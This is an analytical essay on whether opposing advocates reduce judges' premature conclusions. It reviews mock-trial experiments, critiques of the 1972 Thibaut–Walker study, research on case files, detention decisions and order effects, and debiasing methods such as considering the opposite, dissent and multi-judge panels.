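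Damaska also objected that the students only listened. In a judge-led trial the judge questions the witnesses herself, and Damaska regards this questioning as the essence of the procedure, which loses all its possible advantages without it. In the "nonadversary" version the students asked nothing and heard facts already sorted into two opposing groups, as happens in an adversary trial. The researchers admitted that they had simplified but thought they had still moved considerably towards a pure judge-led model. Damaska could hardly find a contrast between the two versions. Having two readers only sharpened the division between the groups of facts. The contrast did not match a difference in closing arguments either, because continental courts also let both sides argue.

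Diamond and Zeisel object that the simulated procedures in the whole series of experiments differ from each other more than real ones do, which looks like the opposite complaint. They point out that in European criminal courts, the prosecution and defence oppose each other and the lawyers suggest most of the evidence. The two complaints are compatible, because a real judge-led trial has both an inquiring judge and opposing lawyers, and the 1972 simulation of it had neither.

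The judge's silence matters for Fuller's argument as well as for the comparison of legal systems. Fuller's judge forms a preliminary diagnosis because she needs a standard of relevance to run the hearing. A student who only listens doesn't need such a standard, so the experimenters had to plant the early theory themselves. They tested whether two presenters weaken a theory that a judge already holds, but not whether two presenters stop her from adopting it too soon.

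The even balance of the facts troubled Damaska too. He compared the students to the donkey in the philosophical puzzle that stands between two equal haystacks and has no reason to move towards either, so even a slight push decides the outcome. Suppose the earlier cases leave a student with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of guilt, and each fact again has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. With 25 facts on each side, she puts the probability of guilt at 67 per cent instead of 50. With 30 facts for the defendant and 20 against him, she puts it at 24 per cent instead of 14, and would acquit with or without the bias. Damaska suspected that an instruction about reasonable doubt might have removed the difference even among biased students. The experiment therefore concerns a fairly unusual kind of case, although close cases are also the most likely to need a trial.

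Finally, the researchers could not independently establish whether the stabbing was lawful. They could show that fewer biased students convicted after hearing two presenters, but not that this made the verdicts more accurate. Damaska thought it possible, "no matter how unpleasant the thought", that the students who followed their bias reached the correct answer. He may have been right, because someone who learns that most acts of a certain kind were unlawful, and then hears evenly balanced facts about another, has some reason to guess that it was unlawful too. In fairness to the defendant, a criminal court should refuse to convict on such a guess, even though there is some reason for it.

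Damaska distinguishes reducing wrongful convictions from reducing errors of every kind. Suppose that in 100 evenly balanced cases, 70 defendants did use unlawful force. A court that convicts everyone makes 30 mistakes, all of them wrongful convictions. Acquitting everyone would produce 70 mistakes but no wrongful convictions. Many people would prefer the court that acquits everyone, but they couldn't defend that choice by saying the court finds the truth more often.

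In Damaska's corrected version of the result, two people summing up established facts for opposite sides counteract a decision-maker's inclination to convict in close cases better than one person summing up everything. He still called the research useful and stimulating. His version seems fair, and it is worth more than Freedman's word "devastating" implies. Both groups heard the same facts in the same two blocks, so the difference between them has to come from something about having two presenters, not from better investigation. Real trials almost never allow such a clean comparison.

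### Brett's critique and Freedman's reply

Peter Brett published his critique, *Legal decisionmaking and bias*, in 1973. According to Freedman, Brett preferred judge-led procedure chiefly because the judge can look beyond what the parties choose to present, including for evidence that neither side wants to produce. Brett thought this was far more important than any other consideration.

The 1972 experiment could not have detected this advantage, because every student heard the same 50 statements and none could obtain more by asking. If Brett is right about what matters most, the experimenters held constant the one thing that would have favoured the other procedure.

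Freedman answers that a judge who is free to follow every lead can also follow only the one that looks most promising at first. This is Fuller's worry applied to the search for evidence. It makes the advantage Brett describes uncertain, but neither Freedman nor Brett had measured how often judges use their freedom well. Freedman also thinks that a flawed experiment does not refute Fuller's thesis. He is right, but the thesis remains as untested as it was before 1972.

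Brett also drew on the common observation that historians, doctors and others who look for facts manage without opposing advocates. Freedman replies that a scientist seeking a cure for cancer can eventually learn whether the cure works, whereas two people who blame each other for a car accident may never be certain that the verdict was true. This difference explains why litigants might want someone on their side, but it is little help in judging whether advocates make a verdict more accurate. If anything, a field that can check its answers is better placed to learn which methods of finding them work.

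### How long investigators keep looking

Freedman thinks the later North Carolina studies avoided the methodological errors of the first, and he relies mainly on the study Lind and colleagues published in 1973. That study examined how lawyers search for facts, so it could not correct the earlier test of how a decision-maker weighs them. It was still a well-controlled study of a different claim, that partisan lawyers find more facts.

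The researchers asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in the case of Adams and Zemp. They told half to advance one man's interests and made part of their pay depend on a favourable verdict. They told the others to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible" and did not tie their pay to the result. Each student also heard which of these instructions the opposing lawyer had supposedly received.

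The students then had five opportunities to buy facts with points they would rather have kept. Each fact cost more than the last, much as a real lawyer has to work harder once she has found the obvious evidence. The researchers arranged for 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts to favour the student's side. After buying, the students chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

When only 25 per cent of the facts were favourable, the partisan lawyers bought 26 facts on average and the court's lawyers bought about 20. If their instructions had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than 3.3 per cent of the time. When half or three quarters of the facts were favourable, the researchers found no reliable difference. The partisans with the best cases bought fewer facts than the court's lawyers, about 18 against 23, but that difference was not significant either.

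These figures qualify Freedman's account of the experiment. Lind and colleagues counted purchases, and offered the confidence of the court's investigators only as an explanation for them. Partisans in general did not search for longer either, since those with balanced or favourable facts bought no more than the court's lawyers.

The results also give only limited support to Freedman's own claim about partisan lawyers. Lind and colleagues matched the students into pairs and counted how many different facts each pair would have put before the judge. The averages ranged from about 18 to 20, with no reliable difference between any of the arrangements. Partisan lawyers did not bring more facts to court in total, but they changed the balance between the two sides, as the following table shows.

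| Lawyers in the pair | Balance of the facts they found | Balance of the facts they presented |
|---|---|---|
| Both working for the court | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Both working for the court | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| Both partisan | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Both partisan | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| One partisan, one working for the court | 50–50 | 60–40 in the partisan's favour |
| One partisan, one working for the court | 25–75 against the partisan | about 33–67 |
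| One partisan, one working for the court | 75–25 in the partisan's favour | 88–12 |

Two partisan lawyers helped whichever side had the weaker case. Lind and colleagues thought this could help when the first facts to turn up are unrepresentative by chance, because the losing side's extra effort then corrects the skew. Investigators working for the court would pass the skewed evidence on to the judge uncorrected. But the researchers acknowledged that when the first facts are representative, the judge never sees the full strength of the better case.

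The distortion could be large. Suppose each fact again has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and a fair-minded judge hears what the average pair of lawyers presented when the evidence ran 75 to 25 in one side's favour. She would put the probability of that side's account at about 86 per cent if both lawyers worked for the court, and at about 72 per cent if both were partisan. Whether the partisan lawyers moved her towards the truth depends on how often early evidence misleads in real cases, which the experiment didn't settle.

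When only one member of a pair was partisan, that partisan had an advantage regardless of the facts. Lind and colleagues compared this arrangement to German criminal courts, where the defence lawyer works for the client but the prosecutor is less of an advocate than an American prosecutor. They suggested that it might suit a society that wants to favour defendants consistently. For anyone who only wants an accurate answer, the risk is that adding one motivated advocate can distort a picture that neutral investigators would have left balanced.

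Partisan lawyers suppressed most of what hurt their clients, but they passed on slightly more of it when they faced another partisan. Freedman reads this as candour, prompted by knowing that an opponent will expose omissions. Diamond and Zeisel think it may be tactical, as when a defence lawyer asks her own client about his criminal record before the prosecutor can. Lind and colleagues suspected that the students playing the lawyers had mistaken damaging facts for helpful ones. Students who overestimated how much of the evidence favoured them did tend to pass on more unfavourable facts (the correlation between the overestimate and the index of one-sided presentation was −0.60).

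That last explanation fits what psychologists have since found about partisanship. People who take a side seem to change how they interpret the evidence as well as what they choose to report. USC Gould, the University of Southern California's law school, describes later research with Douglas Stenstrom and Stephen Read on the difference between police who build a case for one side and continental investigators who compile a file for everyone. Fuller hoped that advocates would keep the judge from reaching a conclusion too early. If the advocates also reach conclusions too early, the judge's protection must come from their reaching opposite ones.

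Diamond and Zeisel doubt that the extra diligence would survive in practice. Each student had only one case, while a public defender has many. If the early evidence in one case is bad, she might negotiate a guilty plea and turn to a client with better prospects. As a simple test, they suggest giving each participant several cases with different chances of success.

### Who speaks last

Another result of the 1972 experiment bears on Fuller. The side that presented last had the greater effect on the verdict. Psychologists call this a recency effect. The opposite is a primacy effect, in which early material counts for more.

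Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli studied the order of presentation more closely in a *Yale Law Journal* article the same year. They used a case much like the tavern brawl and varied whether the prosecution or the defence went first, and whether each side moved from its weak facts to its strong ones or the reverse. Again the later presentation tended to persuade more. Diamond and Zeisel describe the study as supporting some of the bias experiment's conclusions.

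The recency effect is hard to reconcile with Fuller's theory. If a first impression hardens and the listener then pays little attention to contrary material, the side that opens should have the advantage. But students in these experiments seem to have paid plenty of attention to what they heard second. Diamond and Zeisel report recency as a general finding, which counts against the possible defense that advocates kept the students' minds open. If that were the explanation, the effect should have shrunk or reversed for students who heard a single presenter.

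Pennington (1982) argued in *Witnesses and Their Testimony* that earlier experiments had not simulated courtroom practice adequately. He ran a more realistic test, keeping the structure of a criminal trial while changing the order of the witnesses and their testimony, and got a different result: primacy effects. Spottswood, a legal scholar, likewise argues that going first gives a party a subtle but significant advantage. Spottswood proposes that a neutral person should open the trial by stating the dispute and decide the order of the witnesses, unless the parties agree otherwise.

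In the mock trial in *Order as a Form of Persuasion*, however, whatever came last had the advantage. Results can also depend on whether experimenters ask for one verdict at the end or for opinions along the way. So laboratory evidence doesn't establish that people generally cling to what they hear first. They may still do so when it matches something familiar, which is all Fuller's argument requires, but these experiments varied only the order and so didn't test that.

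### Witnesses who belong to a side

Damaska also proposed a better experiment. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a drunken driver killing someone, and watch the film repeatedly until they had listed every observable fact. Other people would watch it once and serve as witnesses. Some judges would hear a narrative account and then question these witnesses themselves, perhaps with a short file. Others would listen while two lawyers examined and cross-examined witnesses they had prepared. Half the judges in each group would first watch film clips that gave them a preconception about how such events usually happen. Each judge would then list what had happened, and the researchers would compare the lists with the film.

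This design corrects the faults Damaska had found. The judges would weigh testimony instead of accepting facts, the judge-led version would have an active judge, and there would be a right answer. It would also show whether advocates help biased judges more than unbiased ones, because both kinds of judge would be tested with and without advocates. He conceded that his plan had a continental slant, since it separates the facts from the rest of the case more sharply than American trials do.

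Sheppard and Vidmar (1980), in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, similarly used a film to test one part of this process. In two studies, psychology undergraduates played witnesses and lawyers, with 52 witnesses in one study and 51 in the other. The witnesses watched a film of a fight. A different student lawyer then interviewed each witness under either an adversary or a nonadversary procedure, and the witnesses testified a week after seeing the film.

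In both studies, witnesses interviewed by an adversary lawyer shifted their testimony in favour of that lawyer's client. The shift affected how people who had not seen the film, and who judged the case from the testimony, viewed the facts and who was responsible. Damaska had warned that a witness might fill gaps in his memory with what the lawyer seemed to expect, and these studies provided evidence that partisan interviews can change testimony.

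The lawyer's personality mattered a great deal. Sheppard and Vidmar measured Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate other people, and found that adversary lawyers who scored low on it frequently obtained testimony that hurt their own clients. The researchers thought that trained lawyers would probably sway witnesses more than their students had, but recognised that real trials may contain safeguards that a simulation lacks. Cross-examination by the opposing lawyer is meant to be one.

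The 1972 experiment could not have detected this problem because its 50 statements were fixed in advance, so having two presenters could not corrupt them. In a courtroom, the arrangement that weakens a judge's expectation may also give her worse testimony. A study would need to measure both effects in the same trials to determine whether the arrangement helps her overall.

### Students in other countries

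American students might favour two opposed presenters simply because they grew up with courtroom dramas. Because culture might matter in this way, Thibaut and Walker repeated experiments in France, Germany and England. Diamond and Zeisel single out the finding that student groups in all three countries and the United States preferred the adversary procedure to several others, including a single investigator and two investigators. They found this impressive for people from countries that don't use the adversary procedure.

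People can prefer a procedure without judging better under it, and French or German students may have liked adversary trials because they gave the parties more control. Another experiment in the book suggests what people liked. Participants in a dispute were more satisfied when there were two lawyers instead of one, when the lawyer was loyal to the client, and when the client could choose the lawyer. Each feature raised their satisfaction by about the same amount. For observers, only the presence of two lawyers made a difference. Observers, like a judge, have no client to win for, and they apparently wanted to hear from two people.

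Diamond and Zeisel wanted the experiments repeated with a wider range of adults, because students may respond differently from the citizens who serve on juries. They accepted that the laboratory method was sound. Their main reservation was that Thibaut and Walker had concluded from simplified models that the Anglo-American system is superior.

### What two presenters add

The laboratory work supports a narrower claim than the one the Joint Conference adopted. When the agreed facts are evenly balanced, students who already expect a guilty verdict are less likely to follow that expectation if the facts are divided between two opposed presenters. This bears on the bias in the last of Fuller's four marks but not on the error, because nobody knew the right verdict. The researchers also planted the early label, and verdict counts cannot show how much weight a student gave to any particular fact.

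Replacing the single presenter with two advocates also changed several things at once, adding a second voice, a label on each table and an open conflict between the speakers. Two further conditions could have separated these. In one, two neutral clerks would share the reading. In the other, a single clerk would announce, "These are the facts for the prosecution", and later, "These are the facts for the defence". If the single clerk with the labels reduced the bias as much as the two advocates did, a decision-maker would need to know that the case has another side, but would not need an opponent to argue it.

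## Judges who read the case file before the hearing

The experimenters of 1972 had to lead their students to expect guilt, but judges in much of continental Europe routinely form a first theory of a case by reading the file. Their courts are the closest real setting to the situation that worried Fuller, and some of these judges have taken part in experiments.

Besides reading the case file, a German criminal judge must allow the charge before a trial can open. The code of criminal procedure lets her do so only if the defendant's guilt appears "sufficiently likely". Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, give this rule as an example of a legal system requiring a provisional assessment of the evidence. The same court normally tries the case, so the judge starts the hearing having already decided that a conviction is a real prospect.

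This only partly matches Fuller's account, because a judge with a file takes her theory from the police and prosecutors who compiled it, not from her own earlier cases. Damaska treats these as separate dangers. Besides the risk from the file, he cites Jeremy Bentham's remark that judges who are used to seeing criminals readily believe in crime and are generally prejudiced against the accused. Such a judge leans towards guilt before she reads the file. A file about an ordinary burglary might affect her in both ways, but an experiment that compares judges with and without a file measures only what the file adds, since both groups bring the same experience to the case.

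### Trials with and without the file

Bernd Schünemann, a German professor of criminal law, ran simulated trials to find out how reading the case file affects judges. In his 1983 results, as summarised by Kuhn, Enescu and colleagues (2008) in *Wird das Gerichtsurteil von der Reihenfolge der angehörten Zeugenaussagen beeinflusst?* ("Is the verdict influenced by the order in which witnesses are heard?"), judges who had read the file before the hearing convicted more often than judges who had not.

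*Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions*, a later review of German and American simulations by Schunemann and Bandilla (1989), examines what psychologists call perseverance, the tendency to go on being influenced by information that first seemed crucial, even after learning that it is worthless. In some simulations, a witness incriminated the defendant and cross-examination later showed the statement to be wrong or useless. In others, the researchers varied whether the judge knew the investigators' records. Perseverance is close to the strong imprint that Fuller described, though it can occur without a familiar label.

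A higher conviction rate among judges who had read the file doesn't by itself show that they judged worse. They may have learned something true from the file that never came out at the hearing, such as an earlier statement that a witness softened in court. They may also have been deferring to the prosecutor's assessment rather than closing their minds.

The judges may instead have counted the same evidence twice. In the traffic-light example, each side has 25 facts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Suppose the file summarises five of the facts that point to red. The judge reads them, leans towards red, and then treats the same five facts as new evidence when witnesses repeat them at the hearing. Her odds are then 1.2⁵, or about 2.49 to 1, which is a probability of 71 per cent. The judge who discounted every contrary fact by a fifth reached the same figure, but this judge has given the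 contrary facts their full weight. Reminding her to listen to the defence would not help, because she needs to notice that she has heard some of the prosecution's evidence before.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving every judge a file and varying its contents. Rassin, of Erasmus University Rotterdam, used this method with 105 Dutch criminal judges. Each judge read one of two versions of a case file that differed only in details of no value as evidence. If some judges received a version that listed the witnesses without summarising their statements, researchers could measure how much of the effect comes from the incriminating content.

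Schunemann and Bandilla concluded that judges processed information most neutrally when they conducted the trial actively but knew nothing of the case beforehand. Neither German nor American procedure works like that. If the conclusion is right, American procedure helps by keeping the file from the judge but gains nothing by keeping her silent, and Fuller's case for opposing advocates is somewhat weaker, because withholding the file is a simpler remedy. But some of the German experiments used samples that researchers would now consider too small, so the ranking of the arrangements is less certain than the basic finding about the file.

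The recommended arrangement also conflicts with Damaska's point that nobody can question a witness usefully without some idea of the case. A simulated trial is simple enough for a judge to follow without preparation. In a fraud trial with forty witnesses, an active judge with no file might spend the first week questioning the wrong witnesses about irrelevant matters.

### Judges who ordered detention themselves

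A judge who decides before the trial whether to keep a suspect in custody has to assess the suspicion against him. If she later tries the case, she may be reluctant to find that the suspicion was mistaken. Fuller and Randall had a similar worry about a judge who plans her own inquiry.

Researchers in Sweden tested this with 64 judges, who each read eight short criminal cases. In some cases the judges decided on detention themselves, and in others they learned what a colleague had decided. They then rated the defendant's trustworthiness, the strength of each piece of evidence and the evidence as a whole, and gave a verdict. Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge’s brain with science*, a news article that appears to describe this experiment, reports that judges who had denied bail themselves were almost three times as likely to convict as judges who knew that someone else had denied it.

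Both groups knew that the defendant was in custody, so detention alone can't explain the gap. Personal commitment might, but part of the gap could come from selection. Suppose that 60 of 100 judges find the suspicion strong enough to detain a man, and 40 do not. Half of the 60 would convict him at trial, but only four of the 40 would. The conviction rate among judges who detained him themselves is then 50 per cent. Judges who are told that a colleague detained him include the sceptics, so their rate is 34 per cent. The judges who ordered detention convict about one and a half times as often, even though making the order changed nobody's mind. A difference of three to one is much larger, but selection could produce that too with other invented numbers.

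The same Swedish judges rated a new, ambiguous piece of evidence much the same regardless of the detention decision. If ordering detention had made them discount contrary evidence or read unclear evidence as incriminating, these ratings should have differed. The judges seem to have leaned towards conviction without misreading the new evidence.

*Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments on how judges decide, reports a similar finding about police, who tend to be biased against suspects they arrested themselves. If the bias comes from having made the earlier decision, a court can avoid it by assigning the trial to another judge. The court could do this without opposing advocates, and the new judge could still read the whole file.

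### A witness who contradicts the suspicion

The most direct test of discounting among trained lawyers is a German study in which 143 judges and prosecutors, most of them early in their careers, evaluated a case where suspicion fell on the father of a badly injured victim. All of them read a first witness statement that supported the suspicion. They then read a statement from a second witness, who had heard the attacker. In the version given to half the participants, she recognised the father's voice, and in the other she said the voice sounded much too young to be his. Both versions gave the same description of the witness and of the circumstances in which she heard the voice.

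Participants rated her trustworthiness and the reliability of her statement about equally in both versions. But they rated the conditions under which she had heard the voice as poorer when her statement contradicted the suspicion. This effect was small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in those ratings, and the difference between versions was not significant when all three ratings were tested together.

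The pattern was clearer among 519 students. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the witnessing conditions 5.6 on average when the statement fitted the suspicion and 4.9 when it did not. They also found the contradictory statement slightly less reliable. Law students did not differ from the others.

This looks like Fuller's diverted attention. The lawyers explained away the inconvenient witness's evidence by deciding that she had been badly placed to hear, not that she was lying. But some of this could be sound reasoning. A judge with good grounds to think that the father was the attacker also has some grounds to think that a witness who heard a young man's voice heard it poorly. The test would be stronger if another group had started out suspecting a teenager. If that group rated the same witness lower when she recognised the father and higher when she heard a young voice, the starting suspicion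 would be affecting their judgment. The experiment also didn't vary how ordinary the case looked, so it leaves open whether a familiar suspicion is harder to dislodge than a strange one.

### Provisional verdicts halfway through

Engel and colleagues asked whether a provisional view distorts what comes after it. They recruited people from a university subject pool, 221 for one study and 332 for another, and had them decide online whether an employee named Hans had stolen money from a company safe. The evidence against him was that few people knew the access code, a witness was confident of having seen him there, and someone had noticed a car of the rare type he drove. In his favour, someone else had seen him soon afterwards somewhere hard to reach in that time.

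The researchers varied the order of the evidence. They also asked about half the participants, once they had read half the evidence, to think about the case and say which way they leaned. This is a rough imitation of a judge who assesses the file before the hearing. In the larger study, the answers of those who gave a leaning came out as follows. (The figures are averages predicted by the researchers' statistical model.)

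| Evidence read first | Leaned towards guilt halfway | Final estimate of the probability of guilt | Final guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 60.5% | 53.3% | 32.6% |
| Balanced | 26.7% | 59.5% | 45.0% |
| Exculpating | 11.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% |

The order at the end was the reverse of the order halfway. On average, the final judgments of participants who gave a leaning did not differ measurably from those of participants who were never asked for one. Engel and colleagues conclude that legal systems have no need for concern when judges provisionally assess incomplete evidence, since the judges are likely to correct for any bias this creates.

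That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The participants were young people with nothing at stake, and they gave up a view they had held for a few minutes. They had not signed a detention order or admitted a charge, as a judge may have. They also knew they had seen half the evidence, whereas a judge who has read a full file may reasonably think she has seen nearly all of it.

Unlike a trial, the experiment has a standard for the right answer. The researchers chose a version of the case in which, by their calculation, the combined evidence made Hans's guilt more than 99.9 per cent probable. Every group therefore underestimated it badly, and the people who read the defence's evidence last underestimated it most. Giving the defendant the last word made people less accurate in this case, though it may well guard against wrongful convictions, which is why Engel and colleagues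 recommend it.

Participants also interpreted the evidence to fit their verdicts, as Holyoak and Simon's participants had in the libel case. Their ratings of each item of evidence moved towards the chosen verdict by about 4 or 5 per cent of the scale, regardless of the order of the evidence or whether they had said which way they were leaning. So people can drop an early view and still discount the evidence against their final one.

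Professional judges may react differently, and Kuhn and colleagues tested this in Switzerland. They filmed a fictitious hit-and-run trial lasting about twenty minutes, with an expert who incriminated the driver, a witness who gave him an alibi and an eyewitness who also helped him. They edited the film into six versions, one for each possible order of the three, and posted it to all 1,831 criminal judges in the country. Of the 208 who replied, 171 acquitted and 36 convicted.

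Changing when the expert appeared made no difference. The alibi tended to help more when it came early, but not significantly, and the eyewitness helped significantly more when he came late (p = 0.04). Kuhn and colleagues read this as evidence that judges give most weight to what they hear last. The evidence is weak, because only one of the three witnesses showed the effect and the alibi tended the opposite way. If order made no difference, three independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about one time in eight.

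Kuhn and colleagues also mention an older suggestion, only partly supported, that people are swayed by what comes first when they read and by what comes last when they see witnesses in person. This would explain why reading the file pushed Schünemann's judges towards conviction while filmed witnesses had more effect at the end. But Kuhn and colleagues point out that two studies with written material found the late evidence stronger.

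### Observers in real courts

All of these experiments simplify the trial. The Swedish judges worked through eight cases on paper, while a real file can fill a shelf and a hearing can last for weeks. Engel defends such simplification because removing context lets a researcher rule out other explanations. But he still finds the experimental work "surprisingly little legal", given how closely procedure controls what judges do. People who watch or work in courts, by contrast, see the whole procedure.

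In 1977, the American lawyers Abraham Goldstein and Martin Marcus compared criminal procedure in France, Italy and Germany in a *Yale Law Journal* article, calling judicial supervision in these systems a myth in their title. They argued that the police did most of the investigating with little control from judges, and that courts then relied heavily on the resulting files. If they were right, a judge often comes to the hearing with a police officer's theory of the case, and a careful judge may be checking the evidence against an account that nobody with her training has questioned. Benjamin Kaplan, a scholar of procedure who studied German civil courts in the 1950s, was also unimpressed by their efforts to find facts.

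Observation of this kind can show that courts depend on the file, but not that doing so leads them into error. A court that follows an accurate file will be right, and, as Damaska pointed out, real trials rarely reveal whether the verdict was correct. Statistics from real courts have a related weakness. Defendants held in custody before trial are convicted more often than others, but courts also tend to detain people against whom the evidence is strongest.

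Evidence found after a trial sometimes shows that the verdict was wrong. In 2005 a German court convicted Rudolf Rupp's wife and a daughter's former boyfriend of killing Rupp, a farmer. According to the verdict, they had dismembered his body and fed it to the animals, although investigators had found no trace of blood at the supposed scene. In March 2009 Rupp's car was recovered from the Danube with his body inside. A court at first refused a retrial. It accepted that Rupp might not have died in the way the judgment described, but reasoned that the other findings still stood, including that the pair had planned the killing. This is a clear example of people holding on to a conclusion after its basis has gone. But a single case that became notorious because it went wrong doesn't show how often this happens, or whether a trial run by opposing lawyers would have ended differently.

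In many continental courts, lay judges sit beside professional judges and usually don't learn what is in the pretrial file. Engel cites an experiment in which this lack of information put the lay judges at a disadvantage in deliberation. A colleague who knows the file can always mention something they have never heard of. This may make it harder for lay judges to bring the fresh eye that Schunemann and Bandilla wanted.

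### The case for an informed judge

John Langbein's 1985 article "The German Advantage in Civil Procedure" is the best-known American defence of judge-led fact-gathering. Langbein, a legal historian, thought letting rival lawyers prepare and examine witnesses spoiled the evidence before the court could use it. In a German civil case, the judge questions the witnesses and decides which issues to take first, so the court needn't collect evidence on points that turn out not to matter. The lawyers remain partisan. They name the witnesses, suggest lines of inquiry, add their own questions and argue about the facts and the law.

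This gives the defenders a fair answer to Fuller. He argued that opposing interpretations keep a case open, and German lawyers supply them throughout. His premises don't require the lawyers to control the witnesses as well. Langbein also relied on other safeguards: the judge is a career official, she has to write out her reasons, and a higher court can review her findings. Engel reports a study in which the prospect of an appeal made decisions more accurate, which gives the last safeguard some experimental support.

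The answer works better for civil than for criminal cases. A German civil judge mainly reads the two parties' written claims beforehand, each with the evidence that party proposes to bring, so the file contains a dispute. A criminal judge reads what investigators have assembled while working towards a charge. They are supposed to record what favours the suspect too, but no one whose job is to defend him has written the file. Langbein's civil judge has therefore met an opposing interpretation before she forms her first theory. The criminal judge may not meet a developed one until the hearing, after she has already found guilt sufficiently likely.

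Damaska replies more generally that, on the continent, a judge with prior knowledge resembles a scientist who has formed tentative theories about her subject and can still claim to be impartial. A personal stake in the outcome or a closed mind may be grounds to remove her. Continental lawyers, he writes, were baffled when an American court wanted jurors who knew nothing about the killing of Lee Harvey Oswald, which millions had watched on television. They assumed nobody wanted a finding that contradicted the broadcast, and they thought a juror who had seen it could still be fair about everything else.

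He also explains why American lawyers find this hard to accept. An American trial is a contest, and a judge with her own knowledge of the facts can't say who won, because she will keep siding with whichever party's story matches what she knows. Once the parties realise this, they have less reason to put effort into the contest. An informed judge therefore does more damage in an adversary court than in her own system, and Americans distrust her partly because of what she would do to their procedure.

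Damaska is right that having a theory is different from being partial, and Fuller would have to agree, since he thought every judge needs a theory. The issue is how readily a judge gives up her theory, and even a perfectly impartial judge can be slow to do so.

Some continental reformers would keep the judge informed but shorten the file, so that she knows enough to ask questions but not enough to reach a final opinion. In the German experiment with the contradictory witness, some students had read one incriminating statement before they met the witness and others only an outline of the case, yet both groups rated her lower by about the same amount. This is a small reason to doubt that a shorter file would remove the bias, since a few lines that raise suspicion may be enough to produce it.

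## Whether anything short of opposing advocates works as well

Withholding the file, or replacing a judge who has already ruled on detention, changes what the judge knows or believes before the hearing. Other remedies leave her with the file and her early theory but change how she reaches a decision. She can think through the opposite conclusion, listen to a colleague whose job is to object, vote as one of three judges, or write out her reasons. If any of these works as well as a pair of advocates, Fuller and Randall were wrong to write "only". The evidence to match is fairly weak, because the main laboratory study of advocates is still the 1972 experiment, which could not show that they made verdicts more accurate.

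### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases in social judgment arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If that is right, telling a judge to be fair won't help much, since she probably thinks she already is. Telling her to work out how the same evidence could fit a green light gives her a specific task. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, report that Lord and colleagues had no success instructing people to weigh all the evidence impartially, but that considering the opposite showed some promise, even with settled views on capital punishment.

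Stark and Milyavsky tried the method on 468 American law students. Each read a 27-page file about a motorcycle accident and was randomly assigned to represent either the injured rider or the motorist who hit him. The students then predicted what a judge would award and said what settlement they would consider fair. Before answering, half read a warning about partisan bias and listed the weaknesses of their own case.

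Among students who skipped this exercise, the rider's lawyers predicted an award about $8,200 higher than the motorist's lawyers did. Among those who did it, that gap disappeared, and the rider's lawyers predicted about $3,100 less than the motorist's lawyers. But the two sides' views of a fair settlement differed by about $16,000 with or without the exercise. Students with a strong need for closure were more partisan than the rest, though the exercise seemed to help them no less.

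The evidence that the predictions improved is weak, since a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a change this large about seven times in a hundred. An experiment from the 1990s with 98 business students, using the same accident case, found a bigger effect. Listing weaknesses cut the gap from over $20,000 to under $5,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent. Researchers who later tried it with practising lawyers and their real cases could not reproduce the benefit. They suspected that lawyers resist more when they have more invested in the outcome.

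A judge has no client, which should make her easier to correct. But the exercise worked when students predicted what a neutral person would do and failed when they said what they themselves thought was fair. A judge giving a verdict is doing something closer to saying what she thinks is fair.

Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, tested a similar exercise on judges. They described an assault trial in which one witness had served two years for weapons offences, and asked how far his record damaged his credibility. Some judges first had to write down reasons why it would and why it would not. Of the 143 professional judges who answered without this step, seven thought the record counted clearly or strongly against him, compared with none of the 96 who wrote reasons. About three quarters of each group said the record made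 no difference. Among 372 lay judges, the exercise had no effect.

Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87 per cent probability that the exercise had lowered the professionals' ratings, and called this weak evidence. There was little for the method to correct, since most of the professionals were unmoved by the witness's record anyway. None of them had settled on a view of the defendant before they were told to think again, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges who have.

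### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A judge who considers the opposite supplies her own objections, and she may choose ones she can easily answer. She has less control over the objections another person raises. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues Brown and Rogers compared groups in which someone sincerely held a minority view with groups in which someone was assigned to argue for it. The sincere dissenter prompted the others to produce more and better solutions. In related work, Nemeth and her colleagues found that an assigned devil's advocate tended to make people think up further support for the view they already held.

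One plausible reason is that listeners treat assigned objections as a formality. After hearing them, listeners may feel they have considered the other side. A sincere dissenter also keeps objecting when it becomes awkward, and others have to wonder whether he has noticed something.

These experiments measured the thinking that dissent provoked, and more ideas do not necessarily lead to a more accurate verdict. Even so, the results pose a problem for defenders of American trials. A hired lawyer is an assigned advocate, and everybody in the courtroom knows he would have argued the other side if it had hired him first. If only sincere disagreement gets people to reconsider once they have made up their minds, Fuller's advocates should work about as badly as the devil's advocate does.

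Courts with several judges sometimes get sincere dissent without arranging it. Engel describes research on the "counterjudge", a panel member who differs from the majority in sex, race or the appointing president's party. Panels with a counterjudge tend to reach more moderate decisions, and one explanation is that she alerts her colleagues to a concern they then feel unable to overlook. Little of this research is experimental, though, and a moderate decision can still be unjust, as when a panel compromises with the majority's view against a defendant who plainly did nothing.

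### Three people who vote before they talk

Panels can also help without any dissent, because separate people make separate mistakes. Suppose each of three judges has a 20 per cent chance of getting a case wrong, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10 per cent. They lose this protection if they copy each other, which is a reason to have them form their views before they confer.

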